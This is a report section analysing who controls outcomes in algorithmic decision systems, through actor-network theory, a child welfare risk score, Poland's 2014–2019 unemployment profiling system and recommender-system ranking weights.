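| Enrolment | The others take up their roles, often after bargaining | Some larvae attach themselves, and the fishermen's representatives support the project | Supervisors accept the score on condition that they may decline an investigation |
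| Mobilisation | A few come to stand for many | A few larvae and a few delegates stand for all the scallops and fishermen | Past cases stand for future families, and a few managers speak for the staff |

The alliance in the bay didn't last. In later seasons the larvae stopped attaching themselves, and one Christmas the fishermen dredged up the scallops the researchers had been protecting. Many of the fishermen evidently hadn't accepted the plan their delegates had agreed to.

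An organisation that says its staff "helped design" a scoring system may have the same problem. The caseworker who joined two years later never agreed to what the supervisor on the committee accepted. The families usually had no delegates. Their records stand for them, and a family that uses public clinics may leave far more records in a county's databases than one that pays for private care.

### Passage points and black boxes

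An obligatory passage point is a point that others have to go through to get what they want. The researchers in Callon's study turned their question about the larvae into such a point. Latour applies the term to the hydraulic door because everyone who enters has to supply it with a little energy.

The Allegheny score is another example, since staff normally need it to finalise a decision. A supervisor can still decline an investigation after seeing the score, but she can't decide as if it didn't exist. If the family later comes to harm, the file will show that she saw it.

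Something can therefore be unavoidable without having much influence. *Soul of a new machine* argues that an algorithm gains agency when people act on its recommendations. Its example is a livestock disease model that may recommend quarantining one farm or destroying every animal in the area. If officials ignored its recommendations, the model would have no effect on the animals, even if the law required officials to run it.

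In this literature, a black box is something people use for its inputs and outputs without thinking about what is inside. Computer scientists usually mean something narrower, a model too complicated to understand. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, note that anyone with access to a large neural network can in principle inspect all its weights, but can hardly make sense of millions of connections.

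A simple model can also become a black box in the sociological sense. The first Allegheny model used an ordinary statistical method, but its designers still had to choose what to predict and which records to count, and people could have argued about each choice. A supervisor sees only a score on the screen, such as 19, with no sign that a different choice could have made it 14.

Failure and comparison can both open a black box. Latour became interested in the door in Paris because its closer had broken and someone had put up a note saying it was on strike. Fritz and colleagues cite a test in which a criminal risk tool that used 137 features predicted no better than a simple model that used only two, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. A judge who saw only the tool's scores could not have discovered this.

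### Two accounts of agency

Latour and Callon favour full symmetry, which means describing people and things in the same terms. Fritz and colleagues quote Latour on shootings: "It is neither people nor guns that kill." A person with a gun can do things that neither could do alone, so he attributes the action to the two together. Similarly, he says that he, his car, its engineers and the police together make him wear a seat belt.

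According to the editors' introduction to a reprint of Latour's essay on the door, actor-network theory doesn't claim that machines think like people or decide how to act. Symmetry is mainly a rule that stops investigators from assuming at the outset that whoever signed the file determined the outcome. But the rule also leaves them without a simple way to distinguish a reluctant caseworker from a slow software menu.

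Werner Rammert, a German sociologist of technology, instead proposed a graded account with three levels of agency. The table applies these levels to this report's subject.

| Level | Door-closer | Scoring model | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings about a change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can behave differently as circumstances change | Hardly | Within the limits of its data and design | Yes |
| Acts on intentions and can give reasons | No | No | Yes |

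Rammert allows for degrees within each level and leaves some room for describing advanced software as having intentions, if that is how people deal with it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson makes a firmer distinction. According to Fritz and colleagues, she separates the causal agency of things from the intentional agency of people, and calls their combination triadic agency. A user has a goal, a designer builds a product to achieve it, and the product contributes to the outcome. Only the people can be responsible, but working out how much responsibility each bears requires knowing what the product contributed.

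A program that Amazon built to rate job applicants shows why the distinction between causal agency and intention matters. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned it after failing to remove the problem completely. The program had causal agency because it lowered those ratings. The recruiters and designers had intentions, but there is no sign that any of them intended to lower the ratings for this reason.

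Effective control involves intention, so an account that grants agency in degrees suits it better than one that treats people and things as fully symmetrical. A scoring system can change thousands of outcomes without effectively controlling any of them. This also means that sometimes nobody has effective control. If a program lowers women's ratings and no designer, manager or recruiter knows, nobody controls that effect, even if many people could have prevented it.

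### The argument that no single element decides

Actor-network theorists seldom set out their case as a formal argument, but one version of it has four premises:

1. The outcome of a case depends on several elements, some of them people and some of them things.
2. How much difference one element makes depends on the others.
3. An element decides alone only if it would produce the same outcome whatever the others were like.
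4. In a scoring system with a human reviewer, no element does that.

It follows that no single element decides.

The first premise is hard to deny after the cases in earlier sections. The second is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports, and consider only the investigations that result from flags:

| Cut-off | Reports flagged | Flags that supervisors follow | Investigations |
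|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 200 | 60 percent | 120 |
| 17 | 300 | 60 percent | 180 |
| 18 | 200 | 80 percent | 160 |
| 17 | 300 | 80 percent | 240 |

Lowering the cut-off alone adds 60 investigations, and greater compliance by supervisors alone adds 40. Together, they add 120. The extra 20 occur only when both changes happen, so any rule for dividing them between managers and supervisors would be arbitrary.

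The third premise is the weak one, because it says a person decides an outcome only if it depends on nobody and nothing else. By that standard, a general doesn't decide to attack, since the attack also depends on soldiers who obey and rifles that fire. Most people would say he does decide. The argument shows that nobody decides without help, but one person can still have far more control than everyone else.

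The fourth premise is a factual claim and may be false in a particular office. If reviewers accept everything and can't alter the data, the model and its cut-off determine the outcome of each case. Influence can also shift within one system. In *Algorithms*, a summary of her master's dissertation, Buerger (2015) examined start-ups that calculate credit scores from unusual data such as social media activity. She found that the algorithm dominated only some of the steps that turn data into a score, and that people could use their expertise to overrule it at others.

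An investigator who accepts that no single element decides should therefore still find out which elements made a large difference, who could have changed them, and whether those people knew they could.

### Objections and replies

Some critics say that the theory describes how a network holds together without explaining why some people benefit from it and others don't. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, complained in 1993 that sociologists of technology paid too little attention to the consequences of technical choices and to the groups that never get a say in them. Susan Leigh Star (1991) made a related point about standards. She was allergic to onions and had to wait a long time when she asked a fast-food restaurant for a hamburger without them. A standard that works for most customers creates extra work for those it doesn't fit, and researchers who follow the company's managers will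 hardly notice those customers.

Collins and Steven Yearley (1992) attacked symmetry itself. They argued that sociologists can interview fishermen but have to ask marine biologists what scallops do, so treating scallops as actors gives the experts more authority. A study of a scoring system could likewise give the vendor more authority if its only account of what the model does comes from the vendor.

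The theory doesn't have to favour the strong. Latour noticed that his door-closer worked against children, old people and anyone carrying parcels. Researchers can also start with the people affected, as Lee and Björklund Larsen describe Geoffrey Bowker and Star doing for racial classification in apartheid South Africa. A light-brown child with dark-brown parents could be forced to go to school in another district, and neighbours sometimes challenged a classification together.

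Actor-network theory does not require a study to start from any particular point. A study that began with managers at Allegheny County's child welfare agency might describe how they made screening more consistent. One that began with a family might describe a neighbour's three malicious reports and a score the family was not allowed to see. Both accounts could be accurate, but critics are right that an investigator needs some idea of power and fairness from outside the theory to know that the family's account is worth telling.

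Another difficulty is that a network has no natural edge, so an investigator has to choose where to stop. Latour's door closer shuts the door only if people reach the building, which depends on maps and on roads under the Paris ring road. A family's score likewise depends on the company that built the software, the state rules on old files and even the power station.

An analysis can sensibly stop where changing an element would not appreciably affect the outcome in question. The state's rule on old reports might explain why this family got a 19, but the power station can't, because it kept the computers on for every family. Where the analysis stops therefore depends on the question, which is reasonable but open to abuse. A vendor's consultant could ask only how staff used the software and never examine the model's design. A report on a failed system should therefore include where the analysis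 stopped and why.

Fritz and colleagues object to using the word "agency" for software and would prefer a word such as "factor" or "cause". We explain an open window by a person's intention if she opened it to air the room, but we look for a cause if the wind blew it open. They argue that calling software an agent blurs this difference. They also warn against describing an action by its smallest physical part. A man who has shot someone can say that he only bent his finger, and a reviewer could say that she only clicked "accept". Either description leaves out what the person meant to do and what the act meant for someone else.

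Defenders could reply that devices do more than transmit human intentions. Fritz and colleagues discuss the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technology shapes how people see the world. A recruiter who has seen a low rating may judge a résumé more harshly than she otherwise would, in which case the software has partly shaped her intention. Latour (1991) argues in *The Berlin Key or How to Do Words with Things* that things are full of people, since others designed and made them.

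These are good reasons to study devices closely, but they don't require the word "agent". The sentence "The rating made the recruiter less favourable to the applicant" describes Verbeek's effect without suggesting that the software wanted something. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, and the plainer wording is safer in a study of who controls an outcome.

The most serious worry is that symmetry dissolves responsibility. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates when an AI system harms someone:

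- the system itself
- its users
- the managers who chose it
- the organisation
- the data scientists
- the people who supplied the training data
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithm

Each of those involved in a decision can blame another. Latour follows his remark about guns with the claim that the actants must share responsibility, and a company's lawyers might use that claim to shift some of the responsibility to software, which can't pay damages.

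The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls software accountable but not responsible. If it does harm, people can modify, disconnect or delete it. Fritz and colleagues reply that people can repair or switch off a faulty program without calling it a moral agent, and that calling it one could excuse the responsible person too soon. Lee and Björklund Larsen mention a comic book artist whose algorithms did much of the work of assembling detective stories, but law and custom still centred accountability on a human author.

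A defender of actor-network theory can answer that tracing causes and assigning blame are separate tasks. Courts regularly find several people responsible for one accident, and they start by establishing what happened. In the case of the malicious neighbour, the method could show that the three reports, the rule that kept them on file, the weight the model gave them and the single number on the screen all contributed to the investigation. With good comparisons, it might also show which change would have prevented the investigation.

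A diagram of the network couldn't show who ought to answer for the outcome. Suppose one family's neighbour lied and another's made three honest mistakes. The same records pass through the same software to the same supervisor, and both families get a score of 19. Diagrams of the two networks would be identical, but only one neighbour is to blame for lying. Telling them apart requires asking what each neighbour knew and intended. The same questions apply to the managers who kept the rule and to the supervisor who signed.

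## Mapping control in a scoring system: the Polish unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring system to divide unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. A caseworker made the final choice of group, but other officials had already set the questions, the points and the cut-offs. A campaign group later forced the government to release the scoring rules, so outsiders can examine who could have changed the results at each step.

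### Five questions for each step

The procedure below is a synthesis of research on authority, oversight and networks, not an established method. It follows a case through the prediction target, the data, the weights, the cut-offs, the reviewer's decision, the consequences of that decision and any appeal. At each step, an investigator asks:

- What is fixed here?
- Who can change it?
- How many outcomes change if they do?
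- What do they learn afterwards?
- What does changing it cost them?

The third question asks for a number, which one could call the reach of a change:

reach = cases whose outcome would differ / all cases

To estimate it, an investigator can take 1,000 old files, change one element, run the files through the system again and count the people whose result changes. Comparing group totals could miss some of these changes. If 50 people move into a group and 50 others leave it, the group stays the same size, but 100 outcomes have changed.

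Reach measures causal influence, which isn't enough for effective control. The fourth question is therefore whether people find out what their change did, because otherwise they can't steer towards the result they want. The last question is how free they are in practice to make the change. A caseworker may have to argue with her manager every time she makes a change that a minister could make with one meeting.

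### Control diagrams in systems safety

Engineers have a more developed way of diagramming who controls what. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control, not only as chains of component failures. In its diagrams, a controller takes control actions that affect a process, receives feedback about it, and relies on a process model, which is the controller's picture of the process's current state.

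Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every part works. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the software treated a signal from the jolt of the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding such problems in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the control structure. They go through each control action and ask how it could cause harm. For a caseworker who can change an unemployed person's group, the four standard possibilities would look like this:

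| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when she should | She accepts a group that shuts out someone who needs training |
| She acts when she shouldn't | She moves someone out of the group that gets training |
| She acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | She corrects the group after the training places have gone |
| She stops too soon or continues too long | She leaves someone in a group after his health has improved |

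Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen, such as missing feedback or a faulty process model.

### Why Poland introduced the profiles

When work on the Polish system began in 2012, more than two million people were registered as unemployed, a rate of 13.4 percent. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent of registered people got a place on any programme such as training or subsidised work. The law gave priority to people in difficult circumstances, but about 90 percent of the unemployed qualified, so local staff largely decided who got the places.

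The labour ministry had no formal authority to order caseworkers to choose differently, because local governments had run the job centres since 2000. But it could propose laws and develop the software that all the job centres used. In this report's terms, the job centres were the deployers and the ministry was in the vendor's position.

Another problem was health insurance. Anyone who registered as unemployed got it free, and job centres complained that many people registered for that reason alone. The labour ministry had tried to separate insurance from registration, but the finance ministry wouldn't agree.

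The 2014 reform created three "profiles of assistance", which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe as follows:

| Profile | Supposed employability | Help | Duty to look for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | Mainly job placement, with other help if justified | Yes |
| II | Average | The widest range, including training, subsidised jobs and money to start a business | Yes |
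| III | Low | No regular programmes, only outsourced services and special programmes that hardly existed | No |

They estimate that the third profile may have cut off 300,000 to 400,000 people a year from most programmes. But people in it kept their health insurance without having to look for work, so someone who had registered only for the insurance might have been happy to be there.

### From 24 answers to a profile

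The software used 24 questions. It took eight answers from the register, such as age, sex and education, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, with more points meaning lower employability. The software added the points into two variables, D for a person's distance from the labour market and R for her readiness to work. It multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs, which amounts to

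score = aD + bR

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a simpler version with a single total out of 155. More than 22 points put a person in profile II, and more than 59 in profile III. The two descriptions would match if both coefficients were 1.

This example uses an invented applicant and the real point values to show how the points add up in the simpler version. Her other 12 answers add no points.

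| What the file records | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 | 5 |
| Woman | 1 |
| Lower-secondary education | 8 |
| No foreign language | 7 |
| Out of work for over two years | 6 |
| Lives in a remote village | 5 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her a job | 7 |
| Can't say when she could start | 8 |
| Hasn't prepared a CV in the last month | 4 |
| Wouldn't have registered if she had other insurance | 4 |
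| Wants to work mainly to secure a pension | 2 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
| **Total** | **61** |

Her 61 points put her in profile III, where the job centre has almost nothing to offer her. More than half of those points (32) come from facts that neither she nor the caseworker can change during the interview.

The statute required help appropriate to a person's needs, and the minister's regulation listed 15 factors without weighting them. An administrative court later took this to mean that job centres should weigh the factors case by case. The software replaced that judgement with fixed points, some of which reflected views found nowhere in the law. One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The ministry's handbook treated nearly every answer as a sign of a good attitude, including working without a contract, although Polish labour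 law requires a written contract.

### What the score measured

Most countries that profile unemployed people predict something observable, usually whether a person will be out of work for a long time, so officials can later check whether the prediction was right. According to *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?") (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021), the Polish designers instead tried to measure a hidden trait they called "employment potential", much as an intelligence test tries to measure intelligence.

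This made it harder for the caseworker to oversee the software. She could see that a profile was unhelpful to the person in front of her, but no later event could show that the software had measured employment potential wrongly.

The designers judged the scales by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how closely the answers in a set vary together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the separate answers / variance of the total)

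Here k is the number of questions. If people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, the total varies far more than the separate answers do, and alpha approaches 1. But a high alpha doesn't mean a scale is useful. Two questions about the sizes of a person's left and right shoes would have an alpha near 1 but wouldn't help predict their job prospects.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers changed the points to raise alpha. Alpha for readiness rose from 0.395 in the 2013 pilot to above 0.7 in 2014, but alpha for distance was still below 0.6 that December. The researchers link this tuning to some odd scores. Speaking no foreign language counted 7 points against a person, while being out of work for one to two years counted only 2.

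### Cut-offs that fitted a quota

The ministry decided how large the groups should be before it knew how many people needed each kind of help. It wanted 20 percent of the unemployed in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. An internal report from 2013 justified this split by citing practical, economic and strategic considerations and the experience of those involved. A statistician then tested versions of the formula on data from the pilot until the groups were about the sizes the ministry wanted.

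The simplest way to do this would be to rank 1,000 people from the pilot by score and place the cut-offs after the 200th and the 800th. Whether 61 points put someone in profile III would then depend on how many people in the pilot scored higher. If the pilot had included more people in serious difficulty, the same woman with the same needs might have ended up in profile II.

The ministry later changed the target to 15–70–15, and the new formula took effect in 2015. If the groups had started at their intended sizes and the ministry had moved only the cut-offs, 50 of every 1,000 people would have moved from profile I to profile II and another 50 from profile III to profile II, or 10 percent in total. The ministry also changed other parts of the formula, and it expected the revision to affect more than 10 percent of the unemployed, which it described as hundreds of thousands of people. It did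 not consult parliament or the public about the revision.

### How often caseworkers overrode the profile

A caseworker could choose a different profile from the one the software recommended, but she had to justify only a departure, a cost that IPIC's caseworkers also faced. The published rates of correction cover different periods:

- In the first half-year of profiling, in 2014, caseworkers corrected 0.58 percent of profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues. More than half of the staff who did the profiling corrected none, and neither did anyone in 32 percent of job centres. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, gives a rate of just under 1 in 100, also from early statistics.
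- A later figure is below 4 percent. It goes back to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, whose ministry evaluations run from 2014 to the third quarter of 2016. It may not hold for the system's last three years.

The ministry took the low rate as evidence that the tool worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry never properly tested whether the score measured what it was supposed to, and relied instead on the absence of mass objections from staff. Yet the ministry's own documents noted that staff avoided making corrections. In STPA's terms, the feedback it got from caseworkers about the software's mistakes was too poor to support its process model.

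In November 2014, the ministry told job centres about measures to encourage corrections, including a list of standard reasons that staff could select. The correction rate seems to have risen after the first half-year. The list may have contributed by making corrections easier to justify, but staff were also getting used to the system, and nobody compared job centres with and without the list.

Niklas reports that caseworkers mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many areas the software's result was effectively final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

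Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on human oversight focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish system finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape what frontline staff can do. These groups of factors may include the ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, role of managers and working conditions discussed in the 2022 article. Her account fits the Polish evidence better than automation bias alone. Staff in almost a third of job centres never made a correction, which is hard to explain by psychology unless unusually trusting people happened to work in the same offices.

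### Control through data entry

A caseworker could also change a profile without an override. In the invented case, the woman came to the job centre because she needed health insurance and also wanted a job. The regulation allowed for several reasons, but the questionnaire asked for one main reason. The woman gets 61 points if the caseworker selects health insurance, but 57 if the caseworker selects help with finding work, which moves her to profile II. The caseworker can then accept the software's result, and the records show no override.

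The caseworker was not lying when she chose one answer, because both were partly true and the form required a choice. She often faced such choices because the interview questions sounded open, but the software accepted only answers from a list. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness or a criminal record, and no "other" option.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed staff in 190 job centres in 2019. In at least half of the profiles they did, 61 percent of staff reported meeting situations that the listed answers didn't cover, and 82 percent reported rewording the questions. These figures show how much room staff had to shape the answers, but they don't measure how often staff aimed for a particular profile. The 2022 article describes caseworkers who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it, but there is no published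 count of how often they did this.

The survey also asked what staff did if a result seemed wrong:

| Response to a result that seemed wrong | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18 percent |
| Mostly corrected it | 40 percent |
| Corrected it half the time | 9 percent |
| Mostly left it | 24 percent |
| Never corrected it | 9 percent |

If staff who "mostly" corrected results they thought were wrong did so three times in four, and those who "mostly left it" did so one time in four, then staff overall corrected about 59 percent of such results. A correction rate of 4 percent would then mean that they thought only about 7 percent of results were wrong. That is surprisingly low, given that 44 percent of job centres considered the tool useless in daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed, according to an official evaluation reported by Niklas.

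The survey and the correction rates may differ because they come from different years, or because people exaggerate how often they overrule a computer. Another possible explanation is that a caseworker who expects a bad result chooses the answers she enters to avoid it, so she never sees a result that needs correcting.

A caseworker couldn't always reliably control a person's profile by changing an answer. The software hid the formula, so if she didn't know the points, she had to guess which answer would matter. She could also influence only the profiles of people she interviewed, and she couldn't change most of the facts from the register. Still, changing an answer required no written reason, which made it easier than an override and much harder for the ministry to notice.

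### The reach of the ministry and of the caseworkers

The ministry expected its single revision to change the outcomes of more than 100 in every 1,000 unemployed people. Caseworkers' overrides changed about 6 per 1,000 in the first half-year and fewer than 40 per 1,000 according to the later figure. The revision was therefore expected to affect at least 17 times as many people as the early overrides and at least two and a half times as many as the later ones.

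The ministry also made its change once, in one direction. Many caseworkers in almost 350 towns and cities made the overrides, each with her own view of what people needed. One might move an applicant from profile III to profile II while another did the opposite. Both overrides count towards the caseworkers' reach, but they don't add up to a policy.

The comparison is uncertain because the ministry's figure was a forecast and the count for caseworkers leaves out everything they did through data entry. If caseworkers had steered another 60 outcomes in 1,000 by choosing which answers to enter, their total might have come close to the ministry's.

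The ministry didn't get the split it wanted, either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues give the actual shares at the end of each year from 2015 to 2019:

| Profile | Target from 2015 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| I | 15 percent | About 2 percent |
| II | 70 percent | 63 to 68 percent |
| III | 15 percent | 29 to 35 percent |

About twice as many people as planned were in the group that got the least help. The formula could produce the planned shares only if new applicants gave answers similar to those in the data the ministry had used to set it. The people who remained unemployed may have had more serious difficulties, or caseworkers may have filled in the form differently. The ministry had great causal influence over the profiles but only partial effective control. It still had a better chance than anyone else to correct the mismatch, because it could see the shares in its own statistics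 and could have adjusted the formula again.

The next table applies the five questions to the whole system. Some of the costs and feedback are inferences from how the system worked.

| What was fixed | Who could change it | Outcomes affected | What they learned | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trait to measure | Ministry | Possibly all, but nobody counted | Whether staff objected | A new design and pilot |
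| Questions and listed answers | Ministry, with advice from job centres | Unknown | Comments from the pilot | Rewriting and testing |
| Points, coefficients and cut-offs | Ministry | Over 10 percent expected in the 2015 revision | Alpha and the size of each group | Some staff time, but no new law |
| Answers from the interview | Caseworker | Unknown | The resulting profile, at once | Almost nothing |
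| The final profile | Caseworker | 0.58 percent at first, later under 4 percent | Perhaps how the person fared | A written reason and possible trouble with a supervisor |
| Help for each profile | Parliament, and job centres that ran special programmes | Up to everyone in the profile | Employment statistics and audits | Money or legislation |
| Right of appeal | Parliament | Unknown | Complaints and court rulings | Legislation |

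### What each method misses

An STPA diagram of the Polish system would have an arrow from the ministry to the formula and another from the caseworker to the profile. The arrows would look alike, even though the ministry's change affected more than 100 people in 1,000 and caseworkers' changes affected fewer than 40. STPA also has no standard way to show the effort or risk an action involves for the controller, though a careful analyst could list fear of a supervisor among the reasons a caseworker didn't override a profile.

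The result of an STPA depends on whose losses it starts from. The ministry might have listed money spent on people who didn't want a job, while an unemployed person would have listed being refused a training course. The third profile could then look like a safeguard in the ministry's analysis and a hazard in the unemployed person's, even if both used the same diagram.

The five questions also have gaps. They cover one change at a time and can miss the combined effect of two, such as when a county lowers its cut-off just as its supervisors start to follow more flags. They count every changed outcome equally, although someone moved from profile II to profile III could lose a training course, while someone moved from profile I to profile II lost little. Unlike STPA, they don't require a check for actions that come too late or last too long.

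In Poland, the five questions could easily miss the finance ministry too. The ministry didn't act at any step between the prediction target and the appeal, but its refusal to separate health insurance from registration helped create the problem that the designers tried to solve. Leveson's diagrams are better at showing this kind of influence because they can extend up to governments and legislatures. An investigator could sensibly draw the control structure first and then apply the five questions to each controller in it.

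### Did programmers gain the power?

In 2002, the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that information technology was changing who holds discretion in large public agencies. Traditionally, it lay with "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who meet the public and decide individual cases. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, those officials still handle cases, but through software that structures their decisions. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the software handles most cases, and the people who design it, such as analysts and programmers, make the important choices. Bovens and Zouridis worried that these designers were in effect making rules without the checks that apply to lawmakers.

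Poland had a screen-level system with many of the problems they feared, but ministry documents and interviews with twelve people involved in the reform suggest that the ministry's leadership and its labour market department gained more power than programmers and analysts did. The ministry did the work in-house, probably to save money. Its officials drew up the questions and the initial points with managers and frontline staff from eight job centres, largely through discussion and argument. The statistician joined later, with instructions to make the scales more reliable and to produce groups of a set size. The ministry had already made the key decisions by then, though the statistician had some freedom in choosing how to carry out those instructions.

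The usual picture of officials turning a law into code doesn't fit either, because much of the algorithm came first:

| Date | The algorithm | The law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Work begins | |
| January 2013 | First version with questions and points | |
| July 2013 | Pilot begins in 24 job centres | Draft statute opens for consultation |
| December 2013 | Final questionnaire | Draft regulation opens for consultation |
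| March 2014 | | Parliament passes the statute |
| May 2014 | | Minister issues the regulation |

One member of the design team recalled working with incomplete information because the draft law was secret. The questionnaire seems to have shaped the list of factors in the regulation, rather than the other way round. Some designers saw the algorithm as a way around laws they considered bad but couldn't change. The algorithm also let the ministry shrink the priority group from about 90 percent of the unemployed to a planned 60 and then 70 percent, without announcing that there was too little money for the rest.

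The Polish case doesn't refute Bovens and Zouridis in general. Civil servants could write this algorithm themselves because it only added up points. A model that learns from hundreds of variables requires specialists, and the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed made important choices about what to predict. The evidence on the ministry's role also comes partly from people who took part and may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down their own roles. But the Polish case does show that technical design can strengthen ministers and senior officials, who are supposed to answer to parliament, by letting them make political choices that parliament doesn't see.

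Frontline staff from the eight job centres also helped choose the questions and points that thousands of their colleagues later had to use. They influenced far more cases in those meetings than they could have changed by overriding profiles at their desks.

### How outsiders opened the system

The ministry kept the scoring rules secret, arguing that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate their answers. In 2014, the online magazine *Dziennik Internautów* published a leaked questionnaire and internal instructions for job centres. In 2015, the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, formally asked for the algorithm. The ministry refused, Panoptykon sued, and in April 2016 an administrative court ruled that the algorithm was public information.

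Panoptykon then published the questions and the scoring rules. According to Niklas, this helped unemployed people understand the system and allowed some of them to game it, so the ministry's worry had some basis. But secrecy had also prevented anyone outside government from finding out that the cut-offs served a quota.

An individual had much less power. Anyone who refused to be profiled lost their registration as unemployed, and the law provided no way to contest the assigned profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska count the loss of a right of appeal among the system's main effects on social rights. Many people complained under the general rules of administrative law instead, but even a successful complaint would normally help only the person who made it.

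Public bodies had more influence over the system. The Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Under the scoring rules, every woman got an extra point, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018. The government abolished the system in 2019.

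The tribunal's objection was procedural. The constitution required parliament to specify in a statute which personal data the system could use, but the minister had done so by regulation. The ruling didn't depend on how rarely caseworkers disagreed with the software or how the ministry had chosen the cut-offs. Parliament could have met the objection by moving the list of data into the statute, and the ministry could still have decided how many people belonged in each profile.

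## Recommender systems, where the user is the final decision-maker

Unlike a Polish caseworker choosing a profile for somebody else, a person who opens a video app chooses for herself, which gives her some advantages over a reviewer. She knows her own tastes, no manager disciplines her for ignoring a recommendation, and she can close the app whenever she likes. She also finds out within seconds if a video bores her, whereas a caseworker may never learn what happened to an unemployed person.

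A user can't choose a video she never sees. Suppose a platform has 10 million videos and shows her 50 in an evening. She decides which of the 50 to finish, but the software has already filtered out more than 99.999 percent of the collection. If she skips a video, the same software picks the next one.

### What is settled before the click

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, along with an explanation of how it worked. X has changed the system since, but the older version is still a clear example. Each time a user opened the feed, the software picked about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions, roughly half of them from accounts she followed. A model then predicted how likely she was to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

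score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

According to Twitter's documentation, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Reporting a post had a weight of −369.

In a hypothetical example, a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. She has a 2 percent chance of liking a political provocation and a 3 percent chance of replying. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 13.5, and other actions are ignored, the garden photo scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and the provocation scores 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415, so the provocation comes first. If an engineer cut the weight of a reply to 1, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.04, and the garden photo would come first, even though the user and the predictions about her had not changed.

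Like a cut-off, the weight a recommender system gives to a signal is partly a policy decision. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had once counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. The company later cut the weight of the angry face to zero, and users had no say in either decision.

The division of work varies between companies, but it usually looks something like this:

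| What is settled | Who sets it | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate pool | Engineers and moderators, from what creators upload | Follow or block accounts |
| The behaviour to predict | Engineers and product managers | Nothing directly |
| The weights | Product managers and executives | Nothing directly |
| The order, including advertisements | Engineers and advertising staff | Scroll past |
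| Autoplay | Designers and product managers | Switch it off, if there is a setting |
| The default feed | Executives, within the law | Switch to another feed, if there is one |

Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it, so doing nothing counts as agreement, as it does with an office form that is easier to accept than to reject.

### Performative power

How much can a platform change what people do by changing these settings? Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure. It is

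P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over every participant u in the set U. F is the set of changes the firm could make, such as a new ranking model. The term z(u) is what a participant does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm made change f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and E averages that distance over chance. The "sup" (supremum) takes the largest effect across all the changes in F, so performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause.

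Suppose four viewers watch 10, 0, 20 and 30 minutes of gambling videos a day. One update would change these figures to 10, 5, 20 and 45, an average change of 5 minutes. Another would remove gambling videos, an average change of 15 minutes. If these are the only two options, the platform's performative power over gambling videos is 15 minutes a day per viewer.

If "dist" is 1 when an outcome changes and 0 otherwise, the measure becomes the largest reach, in the sense used for the Polish ministry, of any change the firm could make. The measure can also apply to creators, in which case an investigator would track how much they change the length or subject of their videos when the platform changes its ranking.

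The measure is practical because an investigator can apply it without knowing what the firm wants or whether the firm gets it. But like reach, it also counts causal influence the firm didn't intend.

Hardt and colleagues connect performative power to intention by distinguishing learning from steering. A firm that learns takes people's behaviour as given and predicts it as well as it can, while a firm that steers chooses a model partly for how it will change people. For example, a platform could try to predict what a viewer with wide interests will watch, or it could narrow her interests until she is easy to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power gains little from steering. A firm with high power can gain more, and a company that runs randomised tests on its users can find out which changes move them the way it wants.

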